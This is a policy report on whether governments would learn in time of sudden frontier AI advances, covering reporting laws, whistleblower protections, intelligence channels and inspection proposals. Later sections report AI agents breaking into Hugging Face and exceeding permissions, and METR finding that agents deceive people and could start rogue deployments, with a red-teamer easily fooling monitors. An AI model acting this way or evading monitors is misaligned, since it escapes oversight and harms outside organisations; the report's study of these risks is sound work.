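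It is much weaker evidence about speed. The companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot check what "promptly" means or calculate the warning gap. They can only estimate how long officials knew before the public did. If Anthropic's pause began in October at the NSA's request, the agency knew at least 32 days before the 2 December warning, or at least 62 days if the pause began on 1 October. The talks reportedly began in the summer, so the true figure is probably higher.

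The companies also had unusually strong reasons to speak up. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and both now plan to replace their own in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. Only a government could coordinate that change across banks, hospitals and military networks. Two labs had found weaknesses separately, so either could expect the secret to come out even if it said nothing. A company whose model had become much better at AI research would have none of these reasons. It would have no flaw that others needed to fix, and it might lose its lead over competitors by telling officials.

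Disclosure has also raised the prospect of new restrictions. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering security clearance requirements, a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limits on what commercial users can do. Foreign researchers at American labs might lose access to their own work. It isn't clear whether these would be formal rules or which agency would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to make such decisions about encryption, which he considers a special case. Some AI researchers and cryptographers are frustrated, according to Reuters' sources.

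Critics also doubt that a pause helps. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research that Americans could not do. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese labs kept working on cryptography and were 90 days behind in that field, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite a warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

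Telling the NSA is also complicated because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian raises only the possibility that it already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet in order to exploit them, and nobody without access to classified information can say whether it did. The same concern would apply to any capability useful for spying. An agency that learns of one early may prefer to use it secretly, without helping the civilian officials who would have to defend against it.

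### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, who heads the intelligence community as director of national intelligence, has also had the broadest responsibility for AI of any federal official since 4 October, when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put him in charge. The group coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

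The public knows very little about the task force's powers. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that Trump had not said what they would be. A president cannot authorize a task force to search or fine companies unless a statute allows it. Clayton's office is part of the intelligence community, so Executive Order 12333 also restricts what it may collect about American companies. The task force has since agreed on dates with the companies that signed the White House accord, but those commitments are voluntary.

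In his public comments on the cryptography case, Clayton called on frontier companies to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" and described cooperation as essential, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). He did not cite any power to compel them.

The task force could still shorten the last part of the warning gap by speeding up decisions. An NSA analyst who learns something alarming from a lab now has a short route to the president, through a director who oversees the agency and runs AI policy. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. But the arrangement doesn't give the analyst any new way to find out what a lab has not disclosed.

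### Spying on foreign labs, and foreign spying on American ones

The law is almost the reverse for a lab in China. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners' property abroad when they have no substantial connection to the United States. Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 both allow agencies to target foreigners overseas. Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, lets agencies collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Collecting them to warn the president about a dangerous Chinese model would easily meet that test.

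In practice, it is hard for an intelligence agency to learn what a model can do. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and export records give some idea of how many advanced chips a company has. But to learn about a model's capabilities, an agency would need to break into the company's network, intercept its staff discussing test results, or recruit someone who works there. Chinese labs know this and can keep their best models on isolated networks. Any American success would be secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence of how often it happens.

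Estimates of how far China is behind reveal little about models that companies have not released. Outsiders can test Chinese models after release, as CAISI has done, and compare them with American ones. But if a Chinese company kept its best model for internal use or for the state, a 90-day estimate of the lag based on released models would be too high, and American officials might not be able to tell by how much.

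Foreign services face no comparable legal barrier when they spy on American labs. Some known cases suggest they would not always need great skill. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, Ding had copied more than 500 confidential files over about a year, starting in May 2022. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI, which believed the hacker was a private individual, did not tell the FBI.

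A rival government could therefore learn about an American capability jump before Washington does. In the cryptography case, VandeHei reports that US officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

### Two tests from nuclear history

The best-documented attempt to predict a rival's secret technical breakthrough concerns the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1948, the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

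American analysts had based their dates partly on how much uranium they thought the Soviets could get. They underestimated both the supply and how much the Soviets had learned from spies, who had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. A US Air Force plane picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific on 3 September, scientists confirmed that it came from a Soviet test, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Apparently no one had told the analysts about the debris, although the government had held the evidence for more than two weeks when they wrote the memorandum.

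US intelligence failed in a different way before India's nuclear tests in May 1998. In 1995, American satellites had spotted preparations for a test at Pokhran, and US diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop. Indian engineers then learned to hide their work, for instance by moving equipment at night. When India exploded three devices on 11 May, the US government had no warning and learned of the tests from India's announcement.

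The CIA asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to investigate. At a press conference on 2 June 1998, he said that the preparations had been hard to detect and analyse. He also blamed the assumption among intelligence and policy officials that India's new governing party would behave as Americans would. The party had campaigned on a promise to consider deploying nuclear weapons. Jeremiah recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts to challenge their assumptions.

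Several of these mistakes could easily happen again with AI. Officials who estimate a lab's progress from its chip supply, as analysts estimated Soviet progress from uranium, could be badly wrong if the lab develops a better training method or steals one. A lab that learns how outsiders monitor it can change its habits, as India did. Officials may also dismiss a company's stated plans, such as OpenAI's published goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because they sound unrealistic.

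The nuclear comparison fails on detection after the event. A nuclear explosion throws out debris and shakes the ground, so the United States knew about the Soviet bomb within weeks even though its forecast had been off by years. When an AI model passes a dangerous threshold, the evidence is a test score on a private server, and the data centre looks no different from above.

Software is also quicker to use once it works. The Soviet Union needed years to turn one successful test into a large arsenal, so a delay of 25 days before Truman's announcement did the United States little harm. On the day a company finishes training a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. But software makes a spy's job easier in one respect, because someone with the right access could copy a model's weights and send them electronically, which was impossible with a bomb. An agency that had the weights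 could then test the model itself.

### Whom the law protects if they speak up

The people who train and test models are best placed to notice a capability jump, and SB 53 protects some of them. Its main whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a suspected violation of the act. They are also protected if they report activities by the company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

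This definition leaves out most of a lab's staff. Suppose an engineer who improves training methods sees a new model double its score on an internal test of AI research. The engineer is not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so the special protections do not apply. A colleague on the safety team would be covered, but would still need grounds to believe that the higher score meant a specific and substantial danger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

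Other laws help the engineer only a little. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation. Building a more capable model violates neither SB 53 nor federal law. An engineer who told an official about such a model simply because the government ought to know could be fired and sued for breach of confidence.

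New York offers whistleblowers even less. Kwon and Casper found no protections for them in the RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026. The European Commission opened a confidential channel to the AI Office in November 2025, but it too is meant for reporting breaches of the law, in this case the AI Act.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would come closer to covering the engineer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors in any role across the industry who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might allow someone to steal a model, or failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The inclusion of national security would help in a case like the cryptography findings. But a whistleblower would have to show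 that the company had failed to respond to a danger, so the bill would not clearly protect someone who reported a new capability that the company was handling well.

### What insiders have told governments so far

Insiders at AI companies have already gone to the US government, but their publicly known complaints were about secrecy and security. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements discouraged staff from reporting concerns to federal regulators and made them give up rewards for doing so. If the allegations are true, OpenAI was restricting a source of information that officials would need.

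William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was valuable information for a government worried about espionage, but it came about seven months after Saunders had left OpenAI, and GPT-4 had been on sale since March 2023.

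No employee is publicly known to have told a government about a capability jump before their company did. Such cases may exist, since an employee who reported in confidence would have good reason to stay anonymous. The Hugging Face attack is a more discouraging example. An OpenAI team noticed the warning signs in May, but there is no public evidence that anyone on the team alerted an official. The team may not have understood how serious the signs were.

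## Would a sudden internal advance reach officials in time?

Officials would probably not learn in time about a sudden advance that a company kept to itself, unless the company or an employee chose to tell someone. California's internal-use summary is the only regular report that would cover such a model. In the worked example below, the summary takes an average of 73 days to reach an official who understands it. Companies have usually announced their advances sooner than that. A warning also has to reach a body that can use it, and Cal OES, which receives the summaries, has few staff for the job and no power to stop a model.

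### Three cases, day by day

Suppose a company's best model suddenly becomes much better at hacking. In case (a), staff use the model inside the company and nothing goes wrong. In case (b), the company releases it four months later. In case (c), the model stays inside the company but injures someone.

Day 0 is the day the capability first exists. The dates also depend on these assumptions:

- The company is a large developer in California, and its staff use the model only in the United States. It plans to sell the model in Europe only in case (b).
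- It notices the jump on day 7, when staff start using the model, and finishes assessing the risk on day 14.
- It sends Cal OES a summary every quarter, covering all assessments finished by a cut-off date. The company takes 7 days to write the summary, and Cal OES takes 7 days to read and understand it.
- In case (b), partners and customers get the model on the same day, day 120. Government testers get it between 30 and 7 days earlier and need 4 days. Thirty days is the most that Executive Order 14409 provides for, while UK AISI got GPT-6.2 Astra 7 days before launch and tested it for 4.
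- In case (c), the company loses control of the model, which injures someone on day 60. The company takes 8 days to trace the injury to its model, about as long as OpenAI took after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. It reports on the last day the law allows, and officials read the report that day.

The wait for the next cut-off date is between 0 and about 91 days, or about 45 on average. An official at Cal OES would therefore understand the summary on

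*day 14 + (0 to 91 days' wait) + 7 days' writing + 7 days' reading = day 28 to day 119*

with an average of about day 73.

| Channel | (a) Internal use, no incident | (b) Release on day 120 | (c) Internal use, injury on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California internal-use summary | Day 28 to 119, average 73 | Day 28 to 119, average 73 | Day 28 to 119, average 73 |
| California incident report | Never | Never | Day 83, or day 69 if there is an imminent danger to life |
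| EU compute notice | Never | Before day 0, but gives only the amount of computation | Never |
| EU incident report | Never | Never | Day 83 if the AI Act applies, which is doubtful |
| US or UK testing before release | Never | Day 94 to 117 | Never |
| Release documents in California and the EU | Never | Day 120 | Never |
| Announcement or private disclosure by the company | Any day from 7, or never | Any day from 7 to 120 | Any day from 7, or never |
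| Employee who tells an official | Any day from 7, or never | Any day from 7, or never | Any day from 7, or never |
| Intelligence agencies | No predictable date | No predictable date | No predictable date |

In case (a), the summary is the only channel with a scheduled date, and even that date is uncertain because the company can choose another reasonable schedule. If the company reported every six months, an official would understand the summary on day 119 on average, and by day 210 at the latest.

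In case (b), the summary would usually come before any test results. Even if testers got the full 30 days, Cal OES would understand the summary before the results arrived almost three times in four, but only because the company waited so long to release the model. If it released the model on day 42, testers with 30 days' access would have results on day 16, while the summary would still take until day 73 on average. Testing before release therefore gives good warning only when companies release models quickly.

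The injury in case (c) might not inform officials any sooner, since Cal OES would already have understood a summary by day 83 about 60% of the time. An injury on day 10 would make more difference, because the incident report would arrive by day 33, before almost any summary. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, which starts in 2027, the report in case (c) would arrive by day 71.

Officials may also learn of an advance from the company's public announcement. For the 2026 models with usable dates, the announcement came one to six weeks after the first known internal use, which would be between day 14 and day 49 here. Even an announcement on day 49 would come before the summary about three times in four. Officials could largely rely on the news for an impressive model that a company wants to sell, but much less for one that the company values mainly for speeding up its own research.

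### Is day 73 soon enough?

That depends on what officials are trying to prevent. Suppose a hostile government will have a comparable model 90 days after the advance, in line with one estimate of how far Chinese models are behind American ones. If officials need 14 days to decide what to do and 30 days to repair the most important computer systems, they have to know about the capability by day 46.

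The summary would arrive by then only about one time in five. The test results in case (b) and the incident report in case (c) would always be too late. If the company told the NSA as soon as it noticed the jump on day 7, officials would have 39 days to spare. But if the hostile government needed a year to catch up, every dated warning in the table would leave enough time.

### What faster research does to the delay

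The delay costs more if the new model speeds up the company's AI research by a factor of *s*, since *D* days then hide *s × D* days of ordinary progress:

| Delay | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the cut-off date, 45 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Average time until an official understands the summary, 73 days | 73 days | 146 days | 292 days |
| Longest time, 119 days | 119 days | 238 days | 476 days |

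At four times the normal speed (*s* = 4), the longest delay would leave officials unaware of what would normally be almost 16 months of progress. To keep unreported progress within what quarterly reporting allows at normal speed, the company would have to report every 46 days at *s* = 2 and every 23 days at *s* = 4.

The fourfold case is pessimistic, since no public measurement shows that a whole company's research has sped up that much. But the table assumes that *s* stays constant. If each improvement made the next one quicker, the hidden progress would be greater than the table shows.

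Officials might not need a report from the company if progress were steady, because they could estimate the strength of private models from public ones. On UK AISI's trend, for example, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. An official using that trend would expect a company's best model to handle tasks about 1.4 times as long after 73 days, and could reasonably prepare for such a model without waiting for proof that it exists.

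The forecast fails when progress departs from the trend. If research doubled in speed and hacking ability kept pace, the model would handle tasks about twice as long after 73 days. A sudden jump could increase the length much more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded UK AISI's trend by a wide margin, so extrapolation would have underestimated two of the most important models of the spring.

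### The three gaps behind the delays

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to three gaps in the rules that governments adopted or proposed in 2025: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points in time, and information that regulators cannot obtain.

Unclear scope best explains case (a), since the EU AI Act may not apply and California has not defined "extensive" internal use. Kwon and Casper accept that internal use is hard to separate from research, because a model can do useful work for the company while researchers study it. Rules that covered every experiment would burden legitimate research, but a broad research exemption would let companies keep almost any internal model outside the law.

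Case (b) shows how assessment at fixed points can fail. The company assesses the model on day 14 and releases it on day 120. In the 106 days between, it may train the model on the company's own code, or copy it and adapt each copy to a different job, without any single change being large enough to require a new assessment. By day 90, the version that testers receive may no longer be the company's most capable.

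The lack of information affects all three cases but matters most in (c), where officials learn of the injury without knowing how the model normally behaved or what it could do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator may need to know how much computation a company uses and what its models do to show that a law covers the company, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

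The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know which developer to ask, and the bill bans deployment without compliance only for models that leave the developer's custody. A company could ignore the bill's other duties and run a powerful internal model for years before anyone found out.

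Kwon and Casper described the rules as of January 2026. Europe has since narrowed this last gap for models that companies plan to sell there, because the AI Office can now demand information about them. The timing exercise supports Kwon and Casper's argument strongly for case (a) but less strongly for case (b), where officials eventually get several independent looks at the model. They leave open whether the light treatment of internal use was a mistake or a sensible choice of priorities.

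### Was SB 53 meant to be an alarm?

SB 53's defenders can fairly say that it was not designed to alert officials to a sudden internal advance. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter 2024 bill, he convened experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), became the basis for SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "extremely light-touch". The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

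A delay of 73 days does little harm to that purpose. Legislators who revise a law once a year can still use a report that arrives a quarter late, and summaries from several years could show them how risks are changing.

But the same legislative analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for "sudden leaps" in capability. SB 53 may help California write a better law after such a leap, but it gives officials little warning beforehand. No other American law provides that warning. The federal arrangements are voluntary, and the laws in New York and Illinois follow California's approach.

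### Who would read the warning?

The exercise assumes Cal OES can understand a summary within a week, which may be optimistic. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the agency's work on SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

If eight companies counted as large developers, they would send 32 summaries a year, which two people could probably keep up with. Judging the summaries would be harder, because the reader has to spot an important result in a company's short account of its own assessment. Cal OES runs the reporting portal through its cybersecurity centre, whose staff are presumably better able to judge a claim about hacking than one about AI research. The agency has also gained some expertise in AI policy, because Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works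 there.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. An official who had read a dozen uneventful summaries might well skim an important one. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions because officials cannot routinely verify the summaries.

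CAISI has testers who could judge a capability claim, but its position is unstable. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

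CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

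The move could shorten the decision stage of the warning gap, because testers would report to people close to the president. Critics fear it could also let political staff alter or play down findings that the industry dislikes. A warning might reach the White House in a day, and officials there could then alter or ignore it without anyone outside knowing.

UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, said UK AISI had more than 150 staff in early 2025, when the AI Office had about 85.

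The AI Office has grown since then. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would still be well below the 160 that the group Pour Demain recommends for 2030, according to Lawfare.

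### Who could act, and with what power?

A body that receives an early warning may have little power to respond, and the bodies with the most power may hear last:

| Body | What it could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Cal OES | Pass incident reports to other authorities, but not restrict the model |
| California Attorney General | Sue for penalties under SB 53, or seek court orders under other state laws |
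| CAISI | Test the model and advise other agencies, if the company provides access |
| UK AISI | Test the model and advise the British government, if the company provides access |
| AI Office | Demand information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures and fine the company, if the AI Act applies |
| White House, Commerce Department and NSA | Ask the company to pause or delay, and in some cases restrict the model through export controls |

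In case (a), Cal OES would be the only one of these bodies with a right to the information. Its staff would have to recognise the danger and find someone who could act on it, but it is unclear whether the law lets them share an internal-use summary with federal agencies. These steps would take time beyond the seven days allowed for reading.

California could sue the company, but that is slow. The Attorney General sued OpenAI almost four months after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In case (a), the company might also have obeyed every law, which would leave the state with nothing to sue over.

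Newsom's advisers have recommended a stronger power that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The state does not have this power yet because the Legislature has not considered the proposals.

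The AI Office has the broadest legal powers over the companies it covers, and it can act within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the European market, would achieve little against a model that was never on sale there.

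The federal government is probably best placed to respond quickly. It used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model in June, and several companies reportedly paused their cryptography research when the NSA asked. Neither case shows that the government could force a company to stop using a model internally, but the NSA case suggests that a company might agree to stop if officials knew enough to ask.

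### Could collecting secrets be dangerous?

Each additional official who learns about an unreleased model, and each additional file about it, increases the risk of leaks or spying. According to the California Legislature's analysis, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, raised a version of this concern when it opposed SB 53, arguing that detailed public reports could expose business strategies and help attackers exploit a model's weaknesses.

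The summaries avoid part of this risk because they are confidential. Kwon and Casper agree that forced disclosure could leak trade secrets, for example through a security breach, and that secure facilities and vetted staff are hard to set up. But they point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle comparable secrets. It is less clear whether an office with two positions could protect such files from a foreign intelligence service.

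The model is an attractive target whether or not the government knows about it. Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to use powerful models before securing them properly, since isolated networks and strict access controls cost money and slow staff down. Keeping officials uninformed would not fix that, and it would leave them unable to help protect the model.

The risk a report adds depends on what it contains. Model weights or a working attack on common encryption would be extremely valuable to a thief. A short notice that a model had passed a certain hacking threshold on a certain date would be much less valuable, although a spy could still learn from it which company to target.

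## What would closer reporting or inspection add?

With closer reporting, officials could learn of an internal advance weeks sooner, mainly because they would not have to wait for the next quarterly report. Inspection would also give them an outside view of the model, so they would not have to rely on the company's account. The least burdensome improvement is probably a duty to notify officials promptly when a model passes a dangerous threshold. The main bill in Congress does not include that duty, but it would put licensed assessors inside the largest companies and let the government stop a model's internal use.

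### What companies would report

Charnock and colleagues list 15 items that companies could disclose about their internal models. Besides capabilities and uses, a company would report whether it has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors, which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. They suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Companies would then report a sudden jump after the update that produced it, and gradual improvement at least every 90 days.

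This would shorten the reporting delay. It would also help officials understand the reports, because they could compare scores over time instead of interpreting a company's summary of its own risk assessment. But the company would still decide which updates were major, and some of the proposed measures would respond slowly to a sudden change. For example, companies would report the share of their computing power used to run internal models as an average over the previous month. If that share jumped from 10% to 70% for the last five days of a 30-day month, the reported average would be only 20%.

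Companies already publish scores on the suggested benchmarks when they release models, so the extra testing should be affordable. They have more reason to worry about rivals, because a change in how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy. Competitors might respond by automating their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing this risk by letting regulators see some details before the public does. They concede that this would not protect a company from a regulator that disliked what it read, but argue that companies benefit from finding dangerous practices early. That argument may not persuade a company that expects officials to block its next launch.

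Some of the list draws on work by Chan and colleagues (2026) on measuring how far AI has automated AI research. The measures include how far staff and computing power have shifted towards internal use, and how long models work without human steering. Officials could use them to judge whether the next jump is likely to come sooner than the last.

Governments currently have to rely on voluntary disclosures and outside estimates. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If that is right, each day of reporting delay now hides about twice as much progress at the company as before.

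### Notice when a model passes a threshold

SB 53 already requires large developers to publish the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous. A short amendment could require them to tell the state within, say, 72 hours of finding that a model has passed, or may have passed, one of those thresholds. Companies would not need to run new tests, and officials would no longer have to wait for the next quarterly summary.

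OpenAI found preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. A 72-hour reporting rule would have required OpenAI to notify the government by 10 August, 24 days before the model went on sale. OpenAI may have told the government privately at about that time, but no law required it to.

Early evidence is often wrong, and a company might have to withdraw some of its notices. That seems tolerable if officials treat a notice as a reason to ask questions and not as proof. A more serious objection is that companies choose their own thresholds and could set them too high. Legislators could add a relative trigger, such as a model completing hacking tasks twice as long as those the company's previous best model could complete. It would also stay useful for longer than a fixed score, although the company would need tests hard enough to measure the difference.

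### The federal reporting rule of 2023

The US government briefly required reports on models in training. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to demand information from developers of the most powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the same as in SB 53, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

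Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun using the act to compel reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly notices of activities planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions.

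President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reporting requirement had lasted about a year, and the department never published what it had learned from the reports.

The proposed rule would have given officials early notice of training plans, but it would have been slow to reveal unexpected results. If a model turned out much stronger than its developer had planned, officials might have waited almost three months for the next notice and another month for answers. Critics also argued that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act for this purpose. A new statute would remove that objection and be harder for the next president to cancel.

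### A wider definition of an incident

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. It published the request on 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

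Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, since the agents downloaded private code. But the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service might not, because it did not involve a third party's systems. In that case, the warning signs inside the company would still have gone unreported until the agents threatened someone else.

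A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable and spares companies from reporting every odd result in a test. It also means OpenAI's amendment would do nothing to reveal a new capability that had not yet led to an attack.

Officials in Europe might get more reports without a change in the law. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls for a broader reading of "serious incident", guided by the purpose of the reporting duty, and for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. It notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A broader reading would take little effort to adopt, but a company could challenge it in court.

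### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, is the best trial of outside inspection so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR assessed each company as a whole, instead of waiting for one model to approach release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such assessments could take place at regular intervals.

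METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR measured agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

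METR studied the agents' motives by examining incidents that companies had disclosed publicly or privately, and cases where agents cheated in METR's own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

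The study of safeguards depended most on inside access. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled these monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in its written reasoning, and METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had read similar notes by the researcher.

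METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face 53 days after the report came out. The attack fit METR's finding that agents often overreach on hard tasks, though it was not a rogue deployment in METR's full sense because OpenAI had started the agents itself. An official who had read the report in May would have had good reason to ask OpenAI how it supervised its agents during tests.

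METR could examine the four companies' monitoring, which OpenAI later placed off limits to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. But the companies had some control over what METR published. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. They did not have editorial control over METR's conclusions.

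As a source of early warning, the report's main weaknesses were its timing and its dependence on the companies' consent. It covered February and March, but the public did not see it until seven weeks after that period ended. Nothing required METR to alert a government if it found something urgent, and any of the four companies could have refused to take part. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, argues that Congress should therefore make outside assessment mandatory.

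### Who should do the checking?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's judgements. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Defense Department would name centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as independent assessors. Federal agencies would keep the final decision.

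These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, because their government sponsors restrict outside work. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days that the order allows for testing. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. The proposal should help officials interpret test results, but it would cover only models that a company planned to release.

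Resident inspectors would be on site whether or not a company planned a release. The usual model is nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. An inspector at a frontier lab could read test results on the day the company got them. The inspector might also shorten the recognition delay by noticing something busy staff had overlooked, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

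The number of inspectors could be small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Four inspectors at each would total about 20, fewer than the 36 people who evaluate models at the AI Office. But hiring them would be difficult because the government would compete with the labs for the same experts.

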